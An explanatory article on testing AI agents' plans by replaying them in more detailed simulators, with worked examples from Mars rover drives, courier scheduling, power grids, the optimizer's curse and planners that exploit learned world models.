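# Testing AI agents' plans by replaying them in more detailed simulators

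## What does it mean to replay a plan in a finer simulator?

Replaying a plan means running an AI agent's finished plan in a simulator that represents the world in more detail than the agent had when it planned. The agent may be a search program that schedules deliveries, a language model that directs a robot arm, or a program that moves files and sends messages. Such agents plan with a simplified description of the world because searching through a fully detailed one would take too long. They therefore can't account for dangers that the description leaves out. A replay restores some of the missing detail, such as how long things take, how objects slide and collide, and what an action disturbs besides its target. Engineers can then find some of the plan's failures before it is used in the real world.

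### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and then 246 metres across Mars on routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, called them the first AI-planned drives on another world (*NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026). They came late in a campaign to climb and explore the rim of Jezero Crater. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that during this campaign the rover drove on steep, fractured slopes with wider tolerances for tilt and slip. A signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so operators can't steer the rover as it drives and instead send a route and learn afterwards how it went.

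Claude worked from orbital photographs and terrain-slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples and drew a continuous path with waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own draft, and wrote commands in the markup language JPL uses for its rovers. JPL's engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover with more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars.

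Neither account names the simulator, but the description fits SSim (short for Surface Simulation), the program JPL's rover drivers use to test their commands. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) explain in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* that SSim takes the command sequences, the rover's saved internal state, the position of its joints and an elevation map of the ground, and runs the rover's actual flight software on them. It outputs the software's event messages and a history of the rover's simulated movements. A run takes around 20 seconds, and the team averaged about 60 runs per planning day. The saved state alone holds several hundred thousand variables, so the figure of 500,000 probably counts mostly settings and readings inside the rover, and it doesn't measure how accurately the simulation represents sand.

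The engineers still changed the route. According to Anthropic, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided that stretch more precisely than Claude had. This is hard to reconcile with JPL's announcement, which says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Anthropic's account is more specific and agrees with Townsend and Maimone (2024), who describe in *Remotely Controlled Mobility* how drivers combine orbital maps with close-range models of the terrain. Anthropic credits the correction to people looking at photographs, not to the simulation.

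### Plans, models and simulators

Claude's waypoints are a plan, meaning a sequence or schedule of actions that the agent fixes before execution. A policy is a rule that picks each action based on what the agent has observed so far. Perseverance uses both. Its AutoNav software maps the ground ahead and selects its own path to the next waypoint. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the paths the rover evaluated at each moment on 10 December. Some of the rover's simpler commands involve no such choice. According to *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022), the rover drives an arc by setting its steering, turning its wheels by an amount calculated beforehand for ideal flat ground, and stopping.

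Designers decide where the plan ends and the policy begins, and they can change that decision later. For more than two years after landing, the Perseverance rover carried out its activities at times the ground team had set in advance. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that in October 2023, onboard software began adjusting the schedule to the conditions the rover met and to how long each activity actually took.

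The planning model is the simplified description of actions, effects and uncertainty that the agent uses to make its plan. For Claude, this was roughly the view from orbit, together with the driving data and experience that JPL's engineers had supplied. The orbital camera resolves about 25 centimetres at best, according to *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025), so smaller rocks don't appear in the photographs.

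An execution simulator runs a plan in more detail than the planning model has, and each run is called a replay. In an open-loop replay, the plan runs unchanged to its end, while in a closed-loop replay, the agent observes what happens and may replan along the way. The simulation ran Claude's waypoints as a finished list, so it was an open-loop test of Claude's plan, even if the rover's own software steered between waypoints.

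Adding detail to a simulator makes it better only if it improves fidelity, meaning how closely the simulator reproduces the parts of the world that matter to the outcome. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) openly describes the simplifications in its simulator. The simulated robot always succeeds in picking up an object if the geometry allows it, sets the object down in exactly the intended position, and never loses its grip. Such a simulator may be good enough to test whether a stacking order makes sense, but it cannot reveal that the robot will drop a wet glass.

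Two further terms describe how a plan can turn out. Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues, in *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications*, call a plan executable if every action in it is applicable in the state in which its turn comes. A valid plan is executable and also reaches the goal. Their toy example is a car on a straight road that has to come almost to rest between the 99 and 101 marks. It has two actions, accelerate and decelerate, and both are always available, so no plan for this car can ever fail to be executable. But if air drag differs a little from the value in the planning model, the car obeys every command and may stop in the wrong place. The plan was valid in the model and is merely executable on the road. (Plan robustness, the probability that a plan succeeds under a stated distribution of conditions, puts a number on this.)

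### Three kinds of hidden failure

A hidden failure is one that appears in a more detailed simulator, or in the world, but not in the planning model. Suppose someone has to get a birthday parcel to a friend and plans to drive to the post office, hand over the parcel and drive home. The planning model contains places and roads, but no clock, delivery times or other people.

The counter may have closed ten minutes before the driver arrives, so the plan stops because the driver can't hand over the parcel. Or the clerk might take the parcel, but it arrives two days after the birthday, so the plan misses its goal even though every step worked. Or every step might work and the parcel might arrive on time, but the plan still causes harm because the driver's car blocks an ambulance while the driver is in the queue.

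Rovers encounter all three. On two Martian days in 2023, Perseverance's wheels pushed against rocks and could not complete the commanded turn. The 2025 paper by Verma and colleagues compares these rocks to icebergs, because only a small part showed and the rest was held fast underground. Photographs of the surface could not have shown how deep they went. An arc command on loose sand can miss its goal unnoticed, because the wheels complete their calculated rotation while the rover slips and covers less ground. A rover can also reach its waypoints while the terrain wears out its wheels. JPL gave Perseverance wheels with a thicker skin because of the wear on the earlier Curiosity rover.

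When the simulator cannot carry out an action, it normally returns an error, but a missed goal or harm along the way produces none. These are latent failures, in which the run proceeds to the end as if nothing were wrong, as when a kitchen robot completes a recipe and leaves the gas on. Finding them takes a failure check, a rule for deciding from the record of the replay whether the plan failed, and someone has to have thought of the right rule. Comparing the final state with the goal will expose the late parcel but not the blocked ambulance, because that plan is valid by the definition of Percassi and colleagues unless the goal includes "do not obstruct anyone". Even with that goal, the check can only detect the obstruction if the simulation contains an ambulance.

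### Tests that resemble a replay

Planning programs commonly come with a validator, which steps through a finished plan and checks that each action is allowed and that the goal holds at the end. This is also a simulation, and it can include the passage of time and continuous change, but it uses the same model as the planner. It can therefore detect a plan that breaks the model's rules, but not errors in the rules themselves. *SCOPE* (2026) first runs its plans, written in the standard planning language PDDL, through a validator and then executes them step by step in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Some plans pass the validator but fail in ALFWorld because a needed object is not found or because the plan opens a container that is already open.

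Engineers also review logs of past runs, which is often called replay too and can be very useful. After one of Perseverance's steering motors turned about 100 degrees further than it should have, JPL's engineers searched older telemetry and found similar unexpected rotation in six earlier drives. But a log records only the consequences of the actions the rover took. If a new plan turns left where the old one turned right, the log doesn't cover what happens after that point, whereas a simulator can compute it.

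A more similar practice is to rerun old plans in a simulator after the software has changed. JPL can convert the saved state of earlier drives so that newer flight software accepts it, and the 2023 paper by Verma and colleagues describes preparations to test an upcoming Curiosity software release on thousands of plans that the rover had already executed on Mars. The method is the same as in a plan replay, but the engineers already know how the plans behave and are looking for faults in the new software.

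Testing a policy differs from replaying a plan. A policy has no fixed list of actions and must choose one in whatever situation it meets, so the tester looks for situations in which it chooses badly. MDPFuzz, a tool that *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) re-examines, generates starting situations, mutates them, and keeps those that expose a weakness or lead to behaviour that earlier tests had not covered. A fault found this way counts against the policy as a whole, whereas a failed replay counts against only one plan, and the same planner may still produce good ones. The two tests overlap in closed-loop replay, where the result depends on both the original plan and the agent's skill in repairing it.

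### Three comparisons

Evidence about replays comes from comparing outcomes at two levels of detail, and it matters a good deal which two.

Comparing the planning model with a simulator reveals what the planning model left out. The household failures in *SCOPE* come from such omissions, and the system uses them to correct its planning model. But when the two disagree, the simulator may be the one that is wrong. It may have a bug or block an action that a real robot could perform, in which case a plan that fails in the simulator might have worked in reality.

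Comparing results from two simulators can show which missing detail accounts for a plan's failure. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), which concerns software that lets a general AI model control a robot arm, compares two conditions. In one, the model chooses an object and a target position, and the object moves there without the arm under simulated physics, stopping if it hits something. In the other, the simulated arm has to move the object. Over 210 episodes, five for each of 42 tasks, the model did considerably better without the arm, so a large part of the failures came from execution and not from its choice of what to put where. Auriga's own method of controlling the arm recovered 68% of the difference in success rate.

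Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence if they share parts. *MLNav* (2022) describes ENav Sim, which JPL has in addition to SSim. SSim is deterministic and works on a reconstruction of the ground around the rover. ENav Sim generates many varied terrains, models wheel slip, and can run large batches of randomised drives. But both run the rover's flight software, so an error in that software could go unnoticed in both.

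Comparing a simulator with the world measures the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what happens in each. This gap is very common in robot experiments. *SIMPACT* (2025), for example, lists actions that succeeded in simulation and failed on the physical robot. JPL raised the maximum tilt that AutoNav may plan for on the Mars rover Perseverance to 24 degrees after thousands of simulated terrain runs had shown safe and successful driving. Soon afterwards, four out of five drives stopped early because the wheels slipped too much on steep, sandy ground. The rover's own slip limits ended those drives, so they don't show that the simulations were wrong about safety, but the simulations had overestimated how far the rover would get.

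A good match between simulation and Mars on one day also doesn't guarantee a good match on the next. In 2022, Perseverance stopped 20 metres into a planned 200-metre drive because its slip on a sand ripple reached 65.5%, above the 60% limit. It had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip. The two AI-planned drives of December 2025 each provide one comparison between simulation and Mars, and the results matched well both times. But the rover drove the route engineers had corrected, so nobody knows how the ripples would have affected it on Claude's original route.

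## How can a plan that passes in its own model fail in a finer one?

A planner checks its plan against its planning model, so a plan can pass simply because the model leaves out whatever will go wrong. Planning models replace a range of values with an average, treat related events as unrelated, omit facts about the world, round off positions and times, and swap hard equations for easier ones. Often these simplifications do no harm. They can make a risky plan look safe, but some of them can also make a safe plan look risky. (A planner that picks the best-scoring of many plans adds an error of its own, because some plans score well only by luck.)

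### Averages in place of distributions

A courier has to drive four legs that take 30 minutes each on average, and the last customer needs a parcel within 130 minutes. A planning model that stores only the averages calculates a total of 120 minutes, so the plan passes with ten minutes to spare.

Now suppose an execution simulator draws each leg's duration from a normal distribution with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 10. If the legs vary independently, the squares of their standard deviations add up to 4 × 10² = 400, so the whole trip has a standard deviation of √400 = 20 minutes. The deadline is then only half a standard deviation above the mean, so the courier is late in about 31% of replays, even though the planning model's average trip time was exactly right.

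*The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002) describes a statistician who drowns while fording a river that is three feet deep on average. It also describes a company that stocks 5,000 units of a perishable antibiotic each month because that is the average demand. In a slow month some of the stock spoils, and in a busy month the company can't sell what it doesn't have. Its average profit is therefore lower than its profit in a month with average demand.

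Sometimes even the average result is wrong. If four couriers set out at once and the customer needs all four parcels, the job ends when the last courier arrives. With the same 30-minute legs, the slowest of four takes about 40 minutes on average. *Flaw of Averages Trilogy* gives this as the reason so many projects run late. Waiting rules have a similar effect. In the simulations of *Robust Parallel Machine Scheduling* (2025), a job never starts before its planned time, even if the jobs before it finish early, so late finishes can delay later jobs but early finishes can't move them forward. If the single courier could not start any leg before its planned time, the trip would take about 129 minutes on average instead of 120.

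But random durations can also leave a plan's average completion time almost unchanged. *Time-reliability optimization of multi-pass underfill dispensing sequences on printed circuit boards* (2026) plans the movements of a machine that fills the gap under computer chips with resin. When each plan for one board was simulated 20,000 times with random travel and processing times, the average was at most 0.16 seconds longer than planned. For example, a plan of 87.55 seconds averaged 87.59. On the largest board, the difference was at most 0.26 seconds. In *BOLT* (2026), which schedules factory work and transport, random durations lengthened the schedules by 1.7 to 3.1%. Jobs kept their planned order, and each started as soon as the jobs before it had finished, so early finishes were not wasted.

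These results are reassuring about average running time but less so about deadlines, because the courier's average didn't change and the plan still failed in 31% of replays. If the circuit board were due at exactly the planned second, roughly half of the runs would miss the deadline. Whether planning with an average duration causes failures depends on the failure check as well as on how much the durations vary.

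A planner can also store the median, the middle value of past records. One method in *Capacity Planning and Scheduling for Jobs with Uncertainty in Resource Usage* (2025) does this for computing jobs whose records contain rare spikes in duration and processor use. The median doesn't reflect how high the spikes go, so a schedule based on it may reserve too few processors. The paper counts underestimates and overestimates separately because they have different effects. If a schedule predicts a peak of 6 processors but needs 10, there are shortages and delays, and if it predicts 10 but needs 6, the company pays for idle machines.

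### Shared causes

The 31% figure holds only if the legs' durations are unrelated, but rain or a football match may slow all four. If the durations of any two legs have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) gains a term for each of the 12 ordered pairs of legs and becomes 400 + 12 × 0.5 × 100 = 1,000. The standard deviation rises from 20 minutes to about 32, and the chance of being late rises from 31% to about 38%.

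With a deadline of 110 minutes, the same correlation would reduce the plan's chance of being late from 69% with independent legs to 62%. Correlation makes very good and very bad days more common, which hurts a plan that usually succeeds and helps one that usually fails.

The effect is larger when a plan relies on a backup. Suppose that each of two vans fails to arrive on 10% of days, and that the second van is a backup for the first. If the failures are independent, both vans fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of days. Now suppose the vans share a depot, and a flood there stops both on 5% of days. If each van still fails on 10% of days overall, it must fail for its own reasons on about 5.3% of the days without a flood (0.05 ÷ 0.95). Both vans then fail on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%, of days. A model that leaves out the flood therefore understates the risk by a factor of about five.

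If the job needs both vans, ignoring the flood makes the plan look less reliable than it is. With independent failures, at least one van is missing on 1 − 0.9² = 19% of days. With the flood, the figure is 10% + 10% − 5.3%, or about 15%, because both vans often fail on the same day, which spoils one delivery instead of two. So an engineer can't correct for shared causes by always adding a safety margin, since the direction of the error depends on how the plan uses the vans. More detail doesn't correct the error by itself. A simulator that modelled every tyre and traffic light would still put the backup plan's failure rate at 1% if it drew each van's breakdowns separately.

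### Facts that the model leaves out

A robot's planning model often consists of true-or-false statements, such as "the block is on the table". For each action, the model lists which statements must be true beforehand and which ones the action changes. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) points out that a household robot needs to know that a greasy spatula is hard to grasp. If the model has no statement about grease, it treats picking up a greasy spatula the same as picking up a clean one.

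Liang and colleagues built a system that learns both from plans that turn out not to be executable and from plans that are executable but not valid. For example, it shows an AI model scenes in which a skill worked and scenes in which the skill failed, then asks the model for a new statement that distinguishes the two.

When a model leaves out a fact that affects what happens next, better predictions of what is visible can't make up for it. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, describe an AI agent that plays unfamiliar video games without instructions and can write a small Python program as its planning model of each game. They give the example of a level that scrolls as the player moves, where the screen can look identical at two places but a step to the right leads to a different next screen at each. A model that treats the screen as the whole state of the game must get one of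 the two wrong. They also prove that if some future sequence of moves would turn out differently after two histories, an adequate model has to represent those histories as different states, even when the screen looks the same. A hidden switch or a timer is enough to create such a case.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that a model can contain everything it needs to predict success at a task and still lack a variable needed to choose between safe actions. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle that it can no longer see. If its model loses track of the obstacle's position, the model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and the robot may not have time to stop.

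A wrong assumption can also keep an agent from finding a plan that works. In one of the games Lehmann and colleagues studied, pistons can carry pieces past obstacles. The agent's model assumed that every piston extends downwards, and a search of all 6,888 states reachable in the model found no way to win. But one piston was mounted on the floor. After the agent guessed that pistons extend away from whatever they are mounted on, it found a plan and finished the level in 45 moves.

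### Coarse positions and times

A planner that checks for collisions once every metre will miss a thin post between two checks. Rounding can also hide how much of a resource is left. One game in *Tycho* shows the remaining moves as a bar of 64 cells. The bar is full at the start and has 63 lit cells after one move, which fits any starting budget from 43 to 127 moves. An agent can't tell from the bar whether it has enough moves to finish a 60-move plan.

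Kurtz, Prentice and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Deployment of a Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Collaborative Multiagent Planning System*, tested a coarse map outdoors with two wheeled robots. The faster robot could make a detour to check whether a shortcut was open while the slower one waited. The planner used a network of points joined by lines, which the researchers drew by hand from overhead images and then adjusted in the field because the images were outdated and not very detailed. The robots couldn't carry out the resulting plans directly because the plans left out obstacles and timing delays, much as many route planners for robots leave out turning and acceleration.

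The team made the plans work by having software on each robot handle the errors. The software treated a robot as having arrived once it was within three metres of a point, steered around an overgrown bush, and could move a target that turned out to be unreachable. A strict open-loop replay of the coordinates would have failed plans that the robots could complete, so a fair replay has to include this software. But the software also simplified the terrain. To decide whether a shortcut was open, it looked for a path to a point 20 metres along the shortcut and treated the shortcut as blocked if that path was more than 20% longer than a straight line, so a fallen tree 30 metres along would not have affected the result.

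### Easier equations

The clearest case of a gap between a planning model and a finer one comes from electricity grids. Operators regularly decide how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost, a problem called optimal power flow. The full equations, known as the AC equations, relate the power on each line to the voltage at its two ends and to the angle between their waves, meaning how far one lags behind the other. They are nonlinear and slow to solve. Operators therefore usually plan with a simplified "DC" version, which assumes that every voltage has its standard value, that the angles are small and that lines lose no energy. (The name is misleading, because the grid still carries alternating current.)

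*Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (Baker, 2019) proves that no solution of the DC optimal power flow (OPF) problem satisfies the AC equations. In the DC version, all the power that leaves one end of a line arrives at the other, so the line flows cancel when the equations are added up across the network, and total generation equals total demand. In the AC version, lines lose some power as heat, so total generation has to exceed total demand, which no DC solution allows.

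The proof assumes that the demand at each point is constant, power flows on at least one line, the matrix that describes the network is symmetric, and every line has positive resistance and reactance (a second kind of opposition to alternating current). Most studies of the problem make the same assumptions. In 5,000 simulated cases on a small test network, the shortfall in generation grew with demand. Baker also argues that generating extra power to cover the losses doesn't fully repair a DC solution, because its voltages and angles still don't fit the AC equations.

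Real grids keep running because operators correct the DC plan before they use it. Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow Solutions*, estimated the smallest correction that would work on a standard set of test networks. On average, operators would have to adjust generators that hold 15.6% of total capacity, and the corrected plan would cost 1.10% more than one made with the full equations. Operators' actual corrections may cost more. Even plans made with the full equations needed adjustments to generators that hold 6.1% of capacity when the solver stopped at a looser tolerance.

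A pass-or-fail replay would reject every DC plan, so it couldn't help choose between them. The size of the correction each plan needs is more informative. The case for the simplified equations has also weakened. Johnson and Shin cite a network of 78,484 connection points for which a graphics processor solves the full problem in about 16 seconds, although deciding at the same time which power stations to switch on remains hard.

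### How far two models can drift apart

If a planning model is only slightly wrong at each step, we can calculate how wrong it can be about the whole plan. The calculation uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Suppose the planning model's and the simulator's predictions of what happens next differ by at most e in total variation, whatever state the plan has reached.

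When the two models run side by side from the same state, their predictions overlap by at least 1 − e, so their random draws can be matched to make both take the same next step with at least that probability. The two runs then stay identical for H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H. When they do, either both fail or neither does, so the models' failure probabilities can differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)^H. For e = 0.01 and a 50-step plan, that bound is about 39%.

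Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for random processes in which the next step depends only on the current state. A fixed plan running in a simulator is such a process if the state includes the number of the current step. They also show that the bound is tight, meaning that some pairs of models differ by exactly this much. Simply adding up the errors gives H × e, or 50% in the example, and for 200 steps it gives an impossible 200%, where the tight bound gives 87%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the same flaw in a standard result about learning agents and repaired it by tracking the overlap. (Their error measure is twice the total variation, so e appears in their formulas as half of it.)

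Lobel and Parr prove tightness using one model in which a good state lasts forever and another in which every step has a small chance of leading to a permanent bad state. A robot that handles a glass 50 times is an example if the planning model has no breakages and the simulator has a 1% chance of one each time. The plan never fails in the planning model, but it fails in 39% of replays.

Most plans do much better than this, because the worst case requires every step to be wrong by the full 1%, every error to lead towards failure, and no failure to be reversible. The difference drops to about 5% if only five of the 50 steps can break the glass, or if all 50 are risky but the robot catches nine slips out of ten. Many differences between models have no effect on the result, such as whether the glass ends up a centimetre further to the left. The bound is already tight, so more careful mathematics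 can't lower it, and a better estimate requires knowing where the errors are. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) draws a similar conclusion and tries to improve how simulators learn instead.

The bound is useless for some plans. The courier's planning model puts each leg at exactly 30 minutes, while the simulator spreads the duration over a continuous range. The two predictions have no overlap, so e is 1 and the bound allows any difference up to 100%, although the actual difference was 31%. The bound also needs a limit on the number of steps, because small differences at each step can add up. A glass with a 1% risk of breaking each time it is handled will break if it is handled enough times. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) discusses states that are almost alike at each step, even though the goal can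 be reached from only one of them.

### A model that is right along the route

The bound requires the two models to agree only in states that the plan can reach. Lehmann and colleagues use this idea to define when a model is route-sufficient for a plan in a game without randomness. Three conditions must hold from the first move to the last: the actual screen must be one that the model allows, the model and the game must agree on whether the level is still running, won or lost, and the next move in the plan must be available in both. If so, the plan stays executable and ends the same way in the game as in the model, even if the model is wrong about everything else.

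A model that reproduces every past move may still not be sufficient for the route a new plan takes, just as a rover's old logs can't test a new route. Lehmann and colleagues compared several ways of maintaining an agent's model of a game, with the same AI model playing in each. In one set-up, software triggered a repair whenever the game model failed its checks. The repaired models correctly predicted 88.1% of the moves tested, and the agent scored 83.07 on a scale up to 100 that rewards finishing levels in few moves. In another set-up, the agent requested a game model only when it wanted one. Those models correctly predicted 16.2% of the moves tested, yet the agent scored 88.49.

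The comparison shows that a model's good match with past moves is a poor guide to how well an agent will play. It doesn't show that bad models are good enough. Each set-up had only one run on 25 games, so the difference in scores could easily be due to which games were in the set. The higher-scoring agent also made most of its moves without advice from the model, and an agent with no model scored 79.07.

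In one game, the final program reproduced all 394 moves in the test. But when the researchers compared it with the game's source code, they found that it had no rule for running out of moves, losing a life or ending the game. The test covered only the successful attempt at each level, so it included none of these events. If the agent had planned a route to the exit that was much too long, the plan would have succeeded in the program, but the player would have lost a life in the game.

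## Why does choosing the best-scoring plan make its score too good?

Most planners score many candidate plans and keep the one with the best score. Every score contains some error, and a favourable error makes a plan more likely to come first. The winner's score is therefore too good on average, even if the scoring method is right on average for each individual plan. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder is probably the one who underestimated the costs.

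Suppose three plans all have a true value of zero, and a simulator independently scores each one point too high or one point too low with equal probability. The best score is +1 unless all three plans score −1, which happens one time in eight. The best-scoring plan therefore scores 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75 on average, although its true value is zero. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, it scores 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler call the average difference between the best-scoring plan's score and its true value the expected disappointment.

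### More candidates and noisier scores

With more candidates, at least one is more likely to have a large favourable error. The best of ten equally good plans scores 1.54 on average, the best of 100 scores 2.51 and the best of 1,000 scores 3.24. The overestimate is also proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so doubling that doubles all of these figures.

Both effects matter when an engineer has a fixed number of replays. With 1,000 replays, the engineer can test ten plans 100 times each or 100 plans ten times each. Testing 100 plans gives more chances of finding a good one, but each plan's average score is about three times as noisy, and the winner is the highest of 100 averages instead of ten. If all the plans are equally good, the winner's score is too high by about five times as much with 100 plans as with ten.

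The disappointment shrinks if some plans really are better than others, because the best plan then doesn't need luck to win. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three plans whose true values are equally spaced. When neighbouring plans are one standard deviation of noise apart, the disappointment is 0.54 and the best plan wins 73% of the time. When they are three apart, the disappointment is 0.07 and the best plan wins 98% of the time. (The original paper had put the disappointment at 0.22 for a spacing of one, because of an error in its simulation.)

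So the winning score is most inflated when the plans are equally good, and in that case picking any of them is fine. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) makes the same point, that the decision isn't necessarily bad but the estimate of what it will achieve is too optimistic. The inflated score becomes a problem when someone also uses it for another decision, such as whether the plan is safe enough to run at all.

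### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the scores with Bayesian methods, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. The adjustment starts from a prior, a distribution of how good plans of this kind usually are. Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t, and the scores add normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The best estimate of a plan's true value is then

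m + (t² ÷ (t² + s²)) × (score − m).

If m is 0 and both standard deviations are 1, a plan that scores 2 has an estimated value of 1. This estimate is right on average for plans that score 2, including those chosen for having the best score, so it needs no further correction for the choice. For the three plans that are all worth zero, t is 0, so the formula gives zero whatever they score.

The adjustment doesn't change which plan comes first when all scores are equally noisy, but it can when some are noisier than others. Suppose another plan scores 3, but its noise has a standard deviation of 2 because it had fewer replays. Its estimated value is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, so the plan that scored 2 is the better choice. Comparing raw scores therefore tends to favour the plans with the fewest replays.

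The formula assumes that the prior describes the candidates, that the size of the noise is known and that the noise averages zero. If an engineer takes the prior from last year's plans and a new planner produces worse ones, the adjusted scores will still be too high. Hierarchical Bayes, an alternative that Gelman describes, can estimate the prior from the candidates' own scores, and it works better when there are many candidates. Neither method corrects for a simulator that leaves out rain and so makes every plan look too fast, because that error doesn't average zero.

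### Plans fitted to a sample of scenarios

Many planners adjust a plan's numbers until it works in every scenario they have sampled, instead of choosing from a list of finished plans. How often will such a plan fail in a new scenario?

Suppose a courier company must set a time allowance for each of a route's 20 legs. It simulates 199 days and sets each allowance to the leg's longest simulated time. The plan then works on all 199 days. On a new day, each leg has a 1 in 200 chance of taking longer than it did on any of the 199. If the legs are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 overruns its allowance is 1 − (199/200)^20, or about 9.5%.

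Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proved a general limit for problems of this kind. If a planner chooses d numbers so that the plan works in N sampled scenarios, the expected probability that it fails in a new scenario is at most d/(N + 1). With 20 numbers and 199 scenarios, the limit is 20/200, or 10%, so the courier company comes close to it.

To see why, suppose we draw N + 1 scenarios and set one aside at random. A plan fitted to the other N fails on the missing scenario only if including it would have changed the plan. Calafiore and Campi call scenarios that have this effect support constraints. A convex problem (explained below) with d variables has at most d of them, so the chance that the missing scenario is one is at most d/(N + 1). In the courier's case, the support constraints are the days that set the allowances, and there can't be more of them than legs.

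Passing all 199 scenarios is much stronger evidence that a plan is reliable if the company fixed the plan before it drew the scenarios. A plan that fails 10% of the time would then have less than one chance in a billion of passing them all. The fitted plan passes because the company chose its allowances to pass those scenarios.

The figure of 10% is an average over all the samples the company might have drawn. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, worked out how far an unlucky sample can depart from it. They proved that the probability of ending up with a failure rate above e is at most

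Σ C(N, i) eⁱ (1 − e)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. This is also the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability e. With 20 variables and 199 scenarios, the formula allows a nearly even chance that the failure rate is above 10%, but only a 1.6% chance that it is above 15%. The bound is exact for problems that always have the full d support constraints, so nobody can improve it without knowing more about the problem.

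It also gives the number of scenarios a planner needs to draw. For a plan with ten variables, 581 scenarios are enough to keep the failure rate at or below 5%, with one chance in 100,000 of being wrong. Lowering the failure limit to 1% requires 2,942 scenarios.

These results hold for any probability distribution, and the planner doesn't need to know it. But the scenarios must be drawn independently from the distribution the plan will face, so a guarantee based on 199 simulated summer days doesn't cover winter. The problem must also have a best solution, with a rule for breaking ties, and the basic theorems assume that some plan works in all the sampled scenarios. *Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010) extends the theory to samples for which no such plan exists, where there can be d + 1 support constraints instead of d.

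The most restrictive condition is convexity, which requires that if two plans both work in a scenario, any blend of them also works and scores no worse than the same weighted average of their scores. Time allowances usually satisfy this. A choice of route does not, because a robot can pass a pillar on the left or on the right but can't take the average of the two paths. Task orders and lists of written instructions aren't convex either, so the d/(N + 1) limit doesn't apply to them. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to non-convex problems and to decision rules that don't optimise anything.

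The convex version is still useful in control engineering. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes using it in controllers that plan a short way ahead, where each scenario is a sampled sequence of disturbances.

Fitting a plan to a sample also removes protection against anything missing from the sample. In an example by Calafiore and Campi, full protection against a one-in-a-million event costs 1,000,000, and ignoring the event costs nothing. A few thousand samples will almost certainly not include the event, so a planner that minimises cost over them will leave out the protection. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad the event is, which the failure rate doesn't measure.

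### Searching a learned world model

The errors so far have come from chance, so more replays would reduce them. A learned world model, usually a neural network trained to predict what happens after each action, has errors that stay the same from run to run. If it wrongly predicts that a cube will slide through the edge of a box, it will do so in every run, so averaging runs won't help. A planner that searches for the best predicted score will tend to find plans that rely on such errors, because the errors improve their scores. Researchers call this exploiting the model. A longer search can make the result worse, because it reaches more of the model's errors.

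Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, looked for signs of this in LeWM, a world model that turns camera images into lists of 192 numbers and predicts how the numbers change. In each of 30 rounds, their planner scored 300 action sequences and used the best 30 to guide the search, for a total of 9,000 sequences per plan. A simulated robot then carried out the whole plan before the planner received a new image.

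LeWM's plans for moving a cube with a robot arm failed in 52 of 150 episodes. For each failure, Zhang and colleagues compared two of LeWM's predictions of how far the final state would be from the goal, one made just before the first plan ran and the other when LeWM planned again afterwards. In 35 of the 52 failures, the predicted distance rose more than fivefold once the model had received an image of the actual result.

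Some rise in cost is normal, because the cost before execution comes from the 30th round of one search and the cost afterwards from the first round of a new one. Zhang and colleagues also chose the fivefold threshold after looking at a third of LeWM's episodes. But with the same planner, threshold and 150 starting positions, their own model, SALT, failed only nine times, and the rise passed the threshold in three of those failures.

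It is less clear how much of the rise came from the search. The study attributes its results mainly to errors that grow from step to step, which would also spoil predictions for sequences chosen at random. However, LeWM's plans failed far more often on this task, even though the two models had similar errors over much of the prediction when they followed recorded trajectories. The search could explain this difference if it led to sequences where LeWM's errors were unusually favourable, but the study didn't test this directly.

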